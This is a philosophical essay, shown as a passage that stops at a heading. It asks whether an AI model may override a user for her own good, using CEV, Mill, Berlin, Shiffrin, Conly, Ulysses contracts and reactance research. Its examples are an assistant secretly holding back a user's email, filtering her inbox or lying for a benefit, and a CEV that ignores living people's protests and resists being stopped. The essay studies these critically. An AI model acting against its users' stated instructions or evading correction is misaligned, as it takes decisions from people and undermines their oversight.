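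The rule that would protect Ruth from an interfering friend therefore would not protect her from a superintelligence. Neither of Yudkowsky's reasons for the rule applies to a mind that predicts people well and has no urge to meddle. But Ruth would need a way to know she was dealing with such a mind, and she can't test its predictions at medium and long distances.

### Would the safeguards stop an override?

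CEV includes several safeguards, but most of them depend on what extrapolated people would say, so they offer limited protection to living people who object.

The AI acts only where extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might block a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. In a comment quoted in the CEV entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, Yudkowsky says that the AI should leave acceptable options open wherever extrapolation leads to several different results. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that extrapolated people might all want protection from an AI that would turn them into paperclips, but disagree about pizza toppings. An AI following CEV would then protect them without interfering with their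 choice of toppings.

This would prevent many overrides, because people disagree about much of what makes a life good. But it would still allow an override that living people oppose if their extrapolated selves agreed on it. Yudkowsky says that a person's present decision counts for something, but a prediction that their future self would be horrified by it may count for more.

Yudkowsky also wanted extrapolated people to be able to prevent things more easily than cause them. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI should not therefore fill our lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This rule restrains an AI with grand plans, but it does less against paternalism, which often consists of stopping people from doing things. It would also make it easier to justify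 holding back Ruth's email. Yudkowsky demoted the rule before he finished the essay because it could make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to undo.

When there is too much spread or muddle, the AI leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, or it shuts down. This safeguard would stop an AI that detected its own uncertainty. But an AI with a misspecified model may find little spread because the model leaves out whatever would have caused it. For example, the travel assistant had no way to represent Ruth's fear of flying, so it was quite confident that she should take the plane.

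CEV would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated selves did not want it to run. Protests from living people would not be enough to make it do so. If someone disagrees with the CEV, Yudkowsky says, complete silence from the AI might be appropriate. He thinks people should work out their own philosophies, and that an AI would harm them by arguing with them or showing its reasoning. They would not have to accept its view, since he denies that a CEV has any moral authority. But without an explanation, they could not tell a wise decision from a malfunction.

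The only safeguards that rely on living people's judgment apply before the AI takes over. Until then, the programmers may halt the project, though Yudkowsky forbids them to adjust the result to their liking. He also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would review the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The Judge could stop any override they noticed and found unacceptable.

Yudkowsky doubts that such a Judge should reject everything shocking. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and notes that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An Arbital article describes ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at its output and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they overrule it, they impose their own mistakes on the future, but if they refuse to look, they may miss a fatal error. A Judge tolerant enough to avoid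 the Greeks' mistake would have to approve some things that most living people would reject, and people have no further veto once the Judge approves.

### Yudkowsky's later position

Yudkowsky later became much more doubtful that people could build a CEV. Arbital presents CEV as a goal for an AI whose makers are extremely confident they can align it, and recommends that the first advanced AI carry out limited tasks instead.

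Arbital also proposes a check in case most people's extrapolated selves would approve of something monstrous, such as owning artificial people as slaves. The AI would extrapolate the project's contributors and let them accept or reject the result of extrapolating humanity. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the extrapolation of humanity without the parts of people that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. If they rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down. The AI could still approve something that a living contributor opposed, because it would consult only the contributors' extrapolated selves.

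Small details of the procedure can decide the outcome. One way to combine people's extrapolated wishes is to let them bargain, on the understanding that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, that the other 99% would create a heaven for all, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For someone in the majority, failing to agree is worth

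0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. The majority would therefore give up the whole future to avoid it. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and agrees that it rules out random dictatorship as a starting point. He adds that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for people with ordinary human intelligence to attempt anyway.

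*AGI Ruin* describes two approaches to alignment. The first is to build an AI that pursues exactly what people's extrapolated selves would want (their coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV), so that it is safe to let it run without accepting human attempts to stop it. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which accepts correction even though its goals differ from ours. Yudkowsky considers CEV out of reach for a first attempt because it is too complicated for the AI to learn. An AI that did implement CEV would have no reason to give way to living people who objected, much like an AI that has reached "fully updated deference" and, by its own estimate, has nothing left to learn from people.

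Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar line in *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website of their book about the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call CEV their "own stab" at deciding whose values an AI should serve, and say it need only solve enough problems to avoid catastrophe. They consider the subject mostly a distraction while nobody can give an AI any particular goal. These doubts are about whether people can build a CEV and whether they should argue about it now, and they do not give living people's objections any more authority over extrapolated wishes.

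### The ideal advisor

Philosophers had similar ideas long before anyone applied them to AI. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 trace them to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a person's future good as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every available action. For example, someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because they think it is water would not want to if they knew what was in it.

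A simple version of this theory fails because informed people have different needs from uninformed people. If you want to see a film, it is good for you to look up when it starts, but your fully informed self already knows and has no desire to look it up. Peter Railton avoids this problem by defining a person's good as what they would want their actual self to want if they were "fully and vividly informed" about themselves and their circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. Michael Smith similarly holds that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual situation. He also expects fully rational people to agree about this.

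These ideal-advisor theories are about what is good for a person, or what they have reason to do, and not about whether anyone else may make them do it. Ruth could accept that her informed self knows best and still tell the assistant not to interfere. Isaiah Berlin warned about this step from knowing what is best for people to imposing it, which rulers take when they coerce people in the name of their "real selves."

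### Is there one fully informed self?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out four of Sobel's objections. One is that people's outlooks change, so each person has a different fully informed self at every moment, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary.

Another objection is that the advisor may be able to judge some lives only by living them, and living one may prevent it from judging another fairly. The best way to become fully informed would then be to live each possible life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering life as a nun after also living as a gambler is different from being a nun, so the memories might not show what that life was worth. The process might also drive the advisor mad.

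Sobel's last objection is that an advisor who had known such perfection might think the actual person would be better off dead, as some people would think about themselves after severe brain damage.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the ideal behind these theories, a bird's-eye view from which a person could survey all the lives open to them. Anyone with that view must also have a particular temperament, so a cautious observer and a bold one could know all the same facts and rank the lives differently.

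The problem gets worse when an AI has to carry out the extrapolation. Comments on the LessWrong post *Alignment* include several objections to CEV, including that a person's conclusions may depend on their mood at the time or the order they heard the arguments in. There is also no standard way to make a person more intelligent, so the designer has to choose one.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that the AI could simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different moments and along different paths, and let them vote and trade as a parliament. This would give one answer without choosing a single self or requiring anyone to live several lives and forget them. It doesn't clearly answer the worry that such advisors would look down on ordinary lives, and if most paths led to madness, a randomly chosen parliament would be mad too. A comment on Arbital suggests limiting the advisor to knowledge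 and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The advisor would then see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 also point out that a theory of what is good for a person has to be right in every case, whereas an AI only needs a method that is accurate enough. One commenter on *Alignment* similarly argues that people would love many possible futures, so an AI could pick any of them. Another guesses that extrapolation is stable when it imagines a person as twice as intelligent and thinking for ten times as long, but may lead to many different results if taken much further.

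This reply works well if the AI only has to choose among things that people would welcome, but it does less to justify an override. If half of the reasonable idealizations of Ruth would send the email and half would hold it, either action is an equally good guess at what she would want. But Ruth has actually asked for one of them, so the disagreement among her idealizations is a reason to do what she asked. Laukkonen and colleagues avoid the problem by not assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

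### Why should Ruth accept the verdict?

Even if Ruth had only one fully informed self, she might reasonably ask why its opinion should matter to her. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati, says one of her arguments starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what they care about. An informed self that had lived a thousand lives might care about things that don't matter to the actual person. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* makes a similar point in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), which says that the limitations idealization removes help shape how people value things. Murphy compares this with an objection to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what people would choose in an imaginary situation. The objection is that the people in that situation are too abstract, because they lack the particular contexts that make decisions possible.

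Rosati objects that the theory treats a person as identical with their current motives, although they may have ideals that conflict with those motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the theory by replying that the ideals are part of the motives. CEV already incorporates this answer, since it extrapolates people towards who they wish to be. But then the advisor's authority comes from ideals that the person actually holds, and it weakens as the extrapolation moves beyond those ideals.

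Sarch (2010) goes further and rejects the claim that something can be good for a person only if they are capable of caring about it. If Sarch is right, an advisor could be correct about what is good for Ruth even if nothing would ever bring her to care about it. This argument defends a theory of well-being, but it makes it harder for an AI to claim that it is doing what Ruth really wants. The AI would be serving her welfare, and would have to defend overriding her on that ground.

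On one reading of Railton, a person's informed self can want them to want only what it could justify to them. An AI that followed this version could depart only slightly from what a person currently wants, or perhaps moderately if the person had the patience to hear its reasons. It would have to persuade Ruth, and if she could see no merit in its reasons, they would not count as showing what was good for her.

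### Would idealized people forbid imposition?

An advocate of idealization can answer all these worries by arguing that most people value running their own lives and would presumably still do so if they knew more. Their idealized selves would therefore tell the AI not to impose anything on them, and the conflict would disappear.

Yudkowsky gives this argument some support. He includes liberty among the values an AI must not lose, and cites the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from all harm and leave them no freedom. He hopes a CEV would choose a few simple background rules that people could understand, rather than optimize the details of their lives. He also guesses that whatever replaced the CEV would contain a bill of rights.

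But he won't guarantee any of this. A libertarian questioner tells him that it seems wrong for a CEV to be able to coerce people, and he agrees that it could coerce them. He suspects that most extrapolated people would permit some effects on people without their consent, such as ensuring that infants grow into adults. He also won't write rights into the initial procedure, because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone, and he expects that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

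Idealized people might also value freedom less than we do. We want to make our own decisions partly because we don't trust anyone else to know better, and an idealized person might see nothing to fear from an AI that did know better. Many adults are glad that their parents overruled them as children. A fully informed Ruth might likewise be glad to have been overruled when she was angry, and still think that she should decide most other things.

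Deception is a hard case for the argument because the person may never discover it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that false beliefs can do people good. For example, patients with inflated confidence in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it. An AI that optimized only for outcomes would learn to tell such lies, and so would an AI that followed idealized preferences, if idealized patients approved of them. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the AI from lying however good the result, so it would not need to predict what idealized patients would approve of. A designer could also forbid it from overriding a person's refusal. This would protect living people better than a prediction about their idealized selves, but it is the kind of fixed rule that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

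The argument succeeds in some cases. Ruth's idealized self may think the email is a mistake but also that the decision belongs to Ruth. If the assistant knows this, it will advise her against sending the email, then send it if she insists. Idealization and deference then lead to the same action, even though the assistant and Ruth still disagree about the email.

Ruth can also do some of the idealizing herself. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model talks with users to help them reflect on their values and express them as preferences for an AI to follow. Ruth states her own conclusions in such a conversation and can correct the AI if it misunderstands her, so if she changes her mind about the email, nobody has overridden her. The questions may still steer her, and she won't get as far as an imaginary Ruth with unlimited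 time would.

In other cases the dispute only shifts to how the person should be idealized. Ruth says she would still want to send the email after thinking it over, and the assistant replies that she is still angry. They now disagree about how much of her anger to set aside when working out what she would want. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) observes that even cautious versions of CEV, which allow for great uncertainty about the result, treat the idealized state as more correct than what people currently say they want. Someone who rejects that ranking has no reason to accept a verdict that depends on it.

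People might still agree on a method of idealization before they know what it will conclude. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They and an atheist might advise each other to extrapolate the values of all humanity, since neither could persuade the other to extrapolate only their own side's. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) interprets this as a story about two sides learning not to impose their morality on each other. But the two sides agree on the procedure because each expects it to favor their own views. In Yudkowsky's telling, the programmers expect the extrapolation to lead everyone to Islam, and he would rather they kept believing that, because otherwise they might be tempted to interfere.

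Arbital compares such an agreement to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but trust the experimental method to settle it. It concedes that people can agree more easily before the AI produces an answer, or if the AI never tells them the answer. But a physicist who dislikes the result can repeat the experiment, whereas Ruth can't repeat the extrapolation. If she objects to its result, the assistant can count her objection as another thing her idealized self would have got over.

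## When an override wrongs the person it benefits

Suppose Ruth's assistant holds back her angry email. By morning she no longer wants to send it, and she still has her job. She may still resent the assistant, and philosophers have offered several reasons why she would be entitled to. Only some of these reasons would apply if the AI really did know better.

### Mill on knowing and choosing

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that adults should be left to run their own lives. One of his two main reasons is that people usually know their own circumstances and feelings better than anyone else does, and care more about how their lives go, so someone who interferes will tend to choose worse for them than they would have chosen themselves. Mill concludes that others may advise and warn an adult but not use force for the adult's own good. Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, quotes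 Mill's view that the mistakes people make against advice do far less harm than letting others constrain them.

This argument weakens if the AI knows better, because its first premise is a generalization, to which the AI may be an exception. An assistant that has read ten years of Ruth's mail might predict her regrets better than she can. But Mill's conclusion is a rule, and a rule can be worth keeping even if it has exceptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if interference usually does more harm than good and nobody can pick out the good cases in advance, someone who judges rules by their consequences should not allow interference. Ruth has reason to want the rule until she can tell whether her assistant has understood her, has misread her or has goals of its own.

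Mill's other reason is that choosing has value of its own. He writes that a man's way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. If directing her own life is part of what makes it good for Ruth, an override takes something from her even when it gets her the better result, and extra knowledge does not prevent that loss. But the loss may be small, and losing her say over one email could matter less to Ruth than losing a job. The argument shows that an override has to give her more than it takes away, which some overrides would.

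Berlin complains that Mill confuses this with a separate claim, that people become critical, original and independent only if they are free. If that were true, an assistant that kept overruling Ruth would leave her less able to judge for herself. Berlin doubts it, arguing that love of truth and fiery individualism have grown at least as often under strict discipline as in more tolerant societies, for instance among the Calvinists of Scotland and New England. How constant overruling affects people is an empirical question.

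### Berlin on the "real self"

Isaiah Berlin's own argument is aimed at a particular way of justifying coercion. It goes as follows:

1. I know what is good for you better than you do.
2. If you were as rational and wise as I am, you would not resist me.
3. So your real self already wants what I want for you.
4. Your real self is the only one whose wishes count.
5. So I can ignore everything you say, and I am not even coercing you.

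Berlin accepts that the first two steps may be true and may sometimes justify coercion. He rejects the third, which equates what a person would choose "if he were something he is not" with what the person does choose. Anyone who accepts that step can dismiss every protest as coming from the self that doesn't count. Berlin describes a ruler who reasons that a law is rational, so rational people would approve of it, and anyone who disapproves must be irrational and needs to be repressed.

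An AI's superior knowledge supports the first two steps but not the third. Even if the assistant accurately predicts what a calmer Ruth would want, the actual Ruth has not chosen it. Accuracy also makes the mistake more tempting, because a good prediction of someone's wishes is easy to confuse with the wishes themselves.

Berlin's objection does not rule out every override. In a 1962 interview on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, he allows that people may need goods such as security whether or not they want them, but insists that curtailing freedom is not the same as freedom. An assistant that holds back Ruth's email could respect this distinction by telling her that it is acting against her will. It would then have to justify the override, which it would avoid by telling her that she doesn't really want to send the email.

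### Shiffrin on the insult

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks paternalism is wrong because of the paternalist's attitude. According to Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Shiffrin counts an act as paternalistic if one person assumes their judgment is better than another's and substitutes it for the other's, whether about the other's interests or about anything else legitimately in the other's control. If you refuse to help a friend put up shelves because you think he ought to learn carpentry and won't do it without a push, you treat him paternalistically, even though you don't coerce him. Gerald Dworkin's definition left it unclear whether an assistant interferes with Ruth if it only withholds help. Under Shiffrin's definition, the assistant is paternalistic if it withholds help because it distrusts her judgment.

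Her argument has four steps:

1. Some decisions belong to a competent adult, whether or not they would decide well.
2. A paternalist takes over such a decision because they trust their own judgment more.
3. Doing so shows disrespect for the abilities that let the person run their own life.
4. So it wrongs the person, even if it helps them.

None of these steps requires the paternalist to be mistaken. Cholbi, in *Identity Threat*, gives the example of Tina, who secretly steers her younger sister Ursula towards the more demanding of two universities. Ursula might admit that Tina is the better judge of universities without admitting that Tina is entitled to choose one for her. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, thinks the insult lies in what an act expresses rather than in its motive, but agrees that being right doesn't excuse the paternalist. For example, a stranger who tells you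 in the street that you dress badly insults you even if the remark is true.

The third step is the weak point. Peter de Marneffe, one of the critics Begon discusses, replies that governments replace citizens' judgment with their own whenever they set a speed limit, and few people feel insulted. Everyone reasons badly at times, so someone who acts on this need not think you are stupid. Cornell partly agrees. If his wife sometimes makes him eat healthier food, she implies only that he has one ordinary failing. A friend who interferes with your smoking offends you less if they smoke too. Cornell thinks paternalism becomes objectionable when it implies that the paternalist's judgment is superior in general.

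An AI assistant would find it hard to pass this test. It has none of Ruth's weaknesses, and if it manages her mail, diary and money, it can correct her in all three. Even if each override were as mild as serving someone vegetables, together they would imply that she can't run her life.

David Enoch's version of the argument suits an AI with good evidence. In Begon's summary, he says you can believe on strong evidence that someone will choose badly without wronging them, but you wrong them if you act on that belief, because their autonomy is a reason to leave it out of your deliberations. On this view, Ruth's assistant could be certain that she will regret the email, and could tell her so, but it could not use that certainty as a reason to hold the email back.

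The method of interference matters too. Cholbi compares three ways Tina could get her sister Ursula into the better university. She could post Ursula's other application too late, exaggerate the nightlife near the better university, or throw away the other university's brochures so that Ursula hardly considers it. Cholbi thinks Ursula has least reason to resent the late application, which only obstructs a choice she has already made, and most reason to resent the discarded brochures, because what we consider worth choosing is closest to who we are. Holding Ruth's email is like posting the application late. If the assistant instead filtered her inbox so that she never learned about the presentation, it would avoid any open clash with her but, by Cholbi's ranking, wrong her more.

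### The case for overruling people

Sarah Conly thinks all this overrates choice. In *Against Autonomy*, she describes a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it's a sports drink. She would grab his arm, even if she had already told him what it was and he didn't believe her. She thinks it would be cruel to let him drink it out of respect for his decision.

Conly then argues that the usual reason for respecting people's choices, that they are rational agents well suited to deciding about their own lives, is false in many situations. She says psychology and behavioural economics have shown this, and that information often doesn't help. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults smoked despite what they had heard about the risks, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. In her view, a smoker who will die because of an error in thinking is in essentially the same position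 as the man with the antifreeze. She concludes that we should stop people from doing themselves grave harm by mistake whenever the intervention does more good than harm, counting its psychological burden as a harm, and she would ban cigarettes on these grounds.

Conly's argument is a good reply to Mill's argument from knowledge but a weaker one to Shiffrin, who never claimed that people choose well. To answer Shiffrin, Conly has to add that autonomy is not valuable enough to make up for what people lose by their mistakes. Someone who thinks people have a right to decide for themselves will not accept that trade-off.

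Conly's argument is also harder to apply to AI than it seems. She defends laws passed by an elected government and does not want individuals to interfere with each other, but Ruth has no vote on her assistant's rules. Conly also says that because everyone shares these weaknesses, they give no group a reason to hold power over the rest. That reasoning would not apply to an AI without the weaknesses.

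Soft paternalists would stop the man with the antifreeze because he doesn't know what he is drinking, but would leave an informed smoker alone. Conly objects that being informed is a matter of degree. A motorcyclist may know the statistics on head injuries yet be unable to imagine living with one. Begon adds that hardly any choice is fully voluntary, so soft paternalists have to decide what is voluntary enough, and may apply a stricter standard to people they already distrust. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) argues that nobody has made a successful case against hard paternalism, as a step towards showing that hard paternalism can be acceptable and even required.

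*Positive Alignment*, a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, aims to guide people without insulting them by overriding their choices. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare an AI to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients want judgment as well as obedience but keep the final choice. The paper calls this "scaffolded autonomy". Ruth's lawyer could urge her not to send a letter, and might refuse to draft it, but should not promise to post it and then leave it in a drawer.

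Laukkonen and colleagues go further in places. They want training that teaches models to resist, when needed, short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. They also suggest that an AI's memory could help it put lasting projects ahead of impulsive requests. If Ruth has told the assistant that she wants to keep her job, this approach seems to favour holding the email, whereas the comparison with a lawyer favours sending it. Laukkonen and colleagues leave the conflict open. They ask when an AI may constrain or resist what someone says they want, and what should happen if its view of the person's long-term flourishing differs sharply from the person's own. They also ask who has the standing to define flourishing, and who would be accountable to whom if such a system failed.

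### Consent at another time

An override can't have the person's present consent, because it goes against what they say now. Its defenders therefore appeal to consent the person gave earlier, will give later or would give in better conditions.

| Consent | With Ruth's email | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | she agrees tonight to wait | the delay, which is then not an override |
| Prior | last month she asked the assistant to hold her angry emails overnight | holding this one, if her request covers tonight |
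| Later | she thanks the assistant tomorrow | nothing tonight, because she has not given it yet |
| Hypothetical | she would agree if she were calm and had seen the slides | at most, a belief that holding the email is good for her |

Gerald Dworkin, whom Cornell quotes, describes a parent's paternalism as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of it. An assistant that relies on Ruth's thanks to justify overriding her makes the same wager, but with an adult who has told it not to.

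Hypothetical consent can be a reasonable way to judge general rules. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone might agree to brief interventions to prevent suicide, long enough to check for depression and try to treat it, because anyone can become depressed. People can debate and reject such a rule, but nobody gets that chance when an assistant predicts what one woman would say on one evening if she were calmer. Cornell doubts that an intervention is permissible just because people would consent to it under better conditions, since they have not actually consented. He suggests asking whether the person could reasonably complain. For example, a man could not reasonably complain that his wife serves him vegetables.

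### Ulysses contracts

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which a person asks in advance to be overruled. The name comes from Odysseus, whom the Romans called Ulysses. He wanted to hear the song of the Sirens, which lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to untie him. Ruth makes a Ulysses contract if she tells her assistant to hold any angry email to her manager until eight in the morning, whatever she says that night.

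When Ruth then orders it to send one, the assistant has two orders from the same person. If it always followed the earlier order, she could never change her mind, and if it always followed the later one, she could never bind herself. Her earlier order has the better claim to be followed if she understood what she was asking for, foresaw the state she is in tonight, and is giving tonight's order because of that state. Odysseus meets all these conditions. He predicted that he would beg, and he begs because of the song.

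The objections to paternalism have much less force here. Berlin's target was a self that somebody else imagined, but Ruth herself made this request. The crew did not have to think they knew better than Odysseus, because they were carrying out his own judgment. Refusing such a contract can itself be paternalistic. According to Begon, Shiffrin says it is paternalistic to give people options they have asked not to have, perhaps in the belief that being tested would improve their characters. Even so, OpenAI would let the user who asked for help with impulsive orders have the lava cake after confirming the exception.

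A contract loses its authority when the later order isn't caused by the state of mind the contract was meant to guard against. Suppose Ruth is angry, but she wants to send the email because she has found a serious error in figures that the board will vote on at seven. She didn't have this in mind when she made the contract, and her anger doesn't explain the order. Or suppose she cancels the contract on a quiet Sunday, when she is as calm as she was when she made it. The assistant then has no reason to prefer the older instruction. A contract she could never cancel would come close to selling herself into slavery, which Mill thought the law should not permit because it uses a person's freedom to give that freedom up.

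In practice, someone has to decide whether Ruth is angry. If her contract applies "when I'm not myself" and the assistant decides when that is, the assistant regains the discretion that the contract was meant to limit. Odysseus's crew could see when the ship had passed the Sirens. Ruth would do better to choose a condition that is just as easy to check, such as the hours between nine at night and eight in the morning, and to name a colleague who can release her in an emergency.

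Dementia is a harder case because it does not pass. Suppose a woman signs a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she ever develops dementia, and years later she has it and seems content. Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* sets out Ronald (not Gerald) Dworkin's view that we protect autonomy for the sake of a person's integrity, not because people choose what is best for them. This view favours following the directive, since it expresses the values she lived by. But she has wishes now too, and her carers might have to ignore all of them to follow it. Like Odysseus, she foresaw her condition, but she will never recover from it to confirm that she meant what she said.

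### Four cases

If a toddler alone in a self-driving car presses the button for manual control, the car should keep driving, and every position discussed here supports this. Mill put the burden of proof on those who would oppose paternalism towards a child, and Shiffrin objects to treating competent adults as if they were children. But Begon notes that people who are not competent may still be entitled to some freedom of action, so the car should not overrule the toddler's choice of song.

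Suppose a drunk man orders his car to give him the wheel. On a public road, the car could refuse because he might kill someone else, which wouldn't be paternalistic. If he is alone on a private track, a soft paternalist would have the car refuse until he is sober, because the drink is affecting his choice. Conly would reach the same answer by weighing an hour's frustration against a broken neck. They could disagree if he had decided while sober, knowing the risks, to get drunk and race. The soft paternalist may then have to let him, while Conly can still ask whether he has made an error that will kill him. If he had fitted the car with a breath-test lock himself, the car should refuse because he had committed to that in advance.

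Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, describe the important role of decision-making capacity in clinical practice. If a patient who has this capacity refuses treatment that would help her, doctors may argue with her but may not treat her against her will. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, considers a patient who refuses treatment because she is afraid of the pain, though she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. Wright fears that an AI built to satisfy preferences would conclude that she "really wants" the treatment and would force or manipulate her into it, which is the third step in Berlin's argument. Wright wants the AI to respect her refusal first and then help her overcome her fear.

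An AI can also wrong this patient without contradicting her. Begon describes a doctor who expects a patient to refuse surgery and so operates before the patient regains consciousness. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed. An AI that anticipates what people want and acts quickly could routinely deny them the chance to refuse.

Groll argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that it is possible to disrespect someone's will even while doing what they want because they want it. Suppose a competent man refuses a feeding tube after a stroke, and his doctor gives way because forcing it on him would be distressing. The doctor has treated the refusal as one factor in the man's welfare, and would have gone ahead if the benefit had been larger. But the man was entitled to have his refusal settle the question. An AI that gives a large but finite weight to people's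 wishes is in the doctor's position, because it would override them if the benefit were large enough.

In the last case the patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. Doctors normally ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Some medical ethicists argue that relatives are biased judges of this and would use a patient preference predictor, software that estimates the patient's wishes from data. Critics worry that if bias is a reason to set aside what relatives report, including wishes the patient carefully thought through, it might also become a reason to set aside what competent patients say about themselves.

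The critics' worry is serious, but the argument for predictors doesn't support overruling competent patients. An unconscious patient has no present wish to override, so others can only guess, and a more accurate guess is better. A competent patient's answer is the actual choice that the software is meant to predict, and researchers can only check its predictions against such choices. Overruling relatives is harder to assess. If a daughter is only estimating her father's wishes, the software's prediction may be more accurate. If she is reporting what he told her, she is passing on his decision, which has more authority than a prediction.

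Advocates for disabled people object more broadly that deciding on someone's behalf always marks them as inferior. Barclay (2024) disputes this in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*. If Barclay is right, what matters is whether the person could have made the decision with help, and a quick, cheap predictor could tempt hospitals not to find out.

### Where the positions agree and where they part

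Apart from Ulysses contracts, most of these positions accept an override if:

- the person can't make the decision now, or lacks a crucial fact that there is no time to get across;
- the harm would be grave and hard to undo;
- advice, a warning or a safer alternative would not prevent it;
- the override ends as soon as the person can decide, and they learn what happened.

The case of the man with the antifreeze and the case of the toddler in the car both meet these conditions. Ruth's does not, because the assistant can show her the slides and let her decide. If she had asked it last month to hold her angry emails, that request would instead justify one night's delay under most positions.

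They still disagree about whether to stop a competent adult who has heard the facts and is about to do something disastrous. Mill, Shiffrin and the soft paternalists leave the decision to that person. Conly would intervene if the disaster would result from an error in thinking and intervening would do more good than harm, and Arneson sees no successful argument against intervening. Better AI predictions would widen this disagreement. Fewer interventions would go wrong, so more would pass Conly's test, but Shiffrin's objection would still apply to every one.

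## When people resist being overruled for their own good

People sometimes accept an override they would be entitled to resent, and sometimes resist one that almost any philosopher would allow. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of when people resist, based on reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom they feel somebody has threatened or taken away.

### How reactance works

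People feel reactance over particular freedoms they believe they have. Ruth assumes she can send an email from her own account, so she will notice if her assistant stops her. She has never expected to choose the server that carries the email, so the assistant can choose one without provoking her. People also tend to react more strongly when the freedom matters more to them.

People may resist a threat to their freedom even when nobody intended one. *Don't touch that dial* (Heatherly, Baker and Canfield, 2023) describes someone who is looking forward to a quiet evening at home, hears that a sibling may take the family car, and suddenly wants to go for a drive. According to the paper's review of earlier research, this resistance, called reactance, is more likely when the language is commanding, when the request conflicts with the person's own goals, and when the restriction seems illegitimate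 or permanent. It is also more likely when the request comes from something that seems like a social being, such as a robot with facial expressions.

The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. People may also get angry, think up counterarguments, or look for information that would help them disobey. The forbidden option often becomes more attractive, as when an age limit makes a video game more appealing to children below that age.

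*Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) explains this attraction by how people connect actions with goals. An action that harms one goal can seem more effective for another, so the worse ice cream seems for someone's diet, the more they expect to enjoy it. Similarly, if the assistant warns Ruth that she could lose her job over the email, sending it may look like an even better way to stand up to her manager. In a pilot study the paper describes, highlighting the consequences of a harmful behaviour made loosely committed people less willing to do it, but strongly committed people more willing. A pilot study is weak evidence, but if the result holds, warnings may fail with the people who are most determined.

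Schumpe and Leander recommend offering people another way to reach the same goal. In one experiment, thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence after researchers gave them a peaceful but exciting way to further their cause. Ruth's assistant could offer to book a meeting with her manager for nine the next morning, so she could confront him without sending the email.

Reactance is stronger just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards. One explanation, which grew out of Brehm's later work, is that people try hardest to restore a freedom when this is difficult but still possible. If Ruth can send the email with one more click, she has no need to fight, and if she can't send it at all, she may give up. She would fight hardest against an assistant she thought she could get round or wear down.

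### How large the effects are

Most research on reactance concerns messages that tell people what to do. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies and finds that language that threatens people's freedom increases reactance compared with milder language, with a correlation of 0.20. This effect is modest. Someone who gets the forceful message will show more reactance than someone who gets the mild one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reactance does not differ significantly between messages that stress the gains from complying and those that stress the losses from not complying.

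Anger also correlated with weaker persuasion in the analysis (−0.23), and negative thoughts did so slightly less strongly. Anger may have made people reject the advice, but people who already disliked the advice may have been angrier when they read it.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. PsyPost reports that it included only personal health topics, such as smoking and drinking, and left out appeals to help others, such as organ donation. The messages were therefore meant for the listener's own good, like the assistant's advice to Ruth. The results mostly fit the theory but varied considerably between studies, partly with the participants' age and gender.

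In all this research, people could ignore advice they disliked. Ruth can't ignore an assistant that refuses to send her email, so the averages are only a rough guide to how she would react.

### Who has the final say

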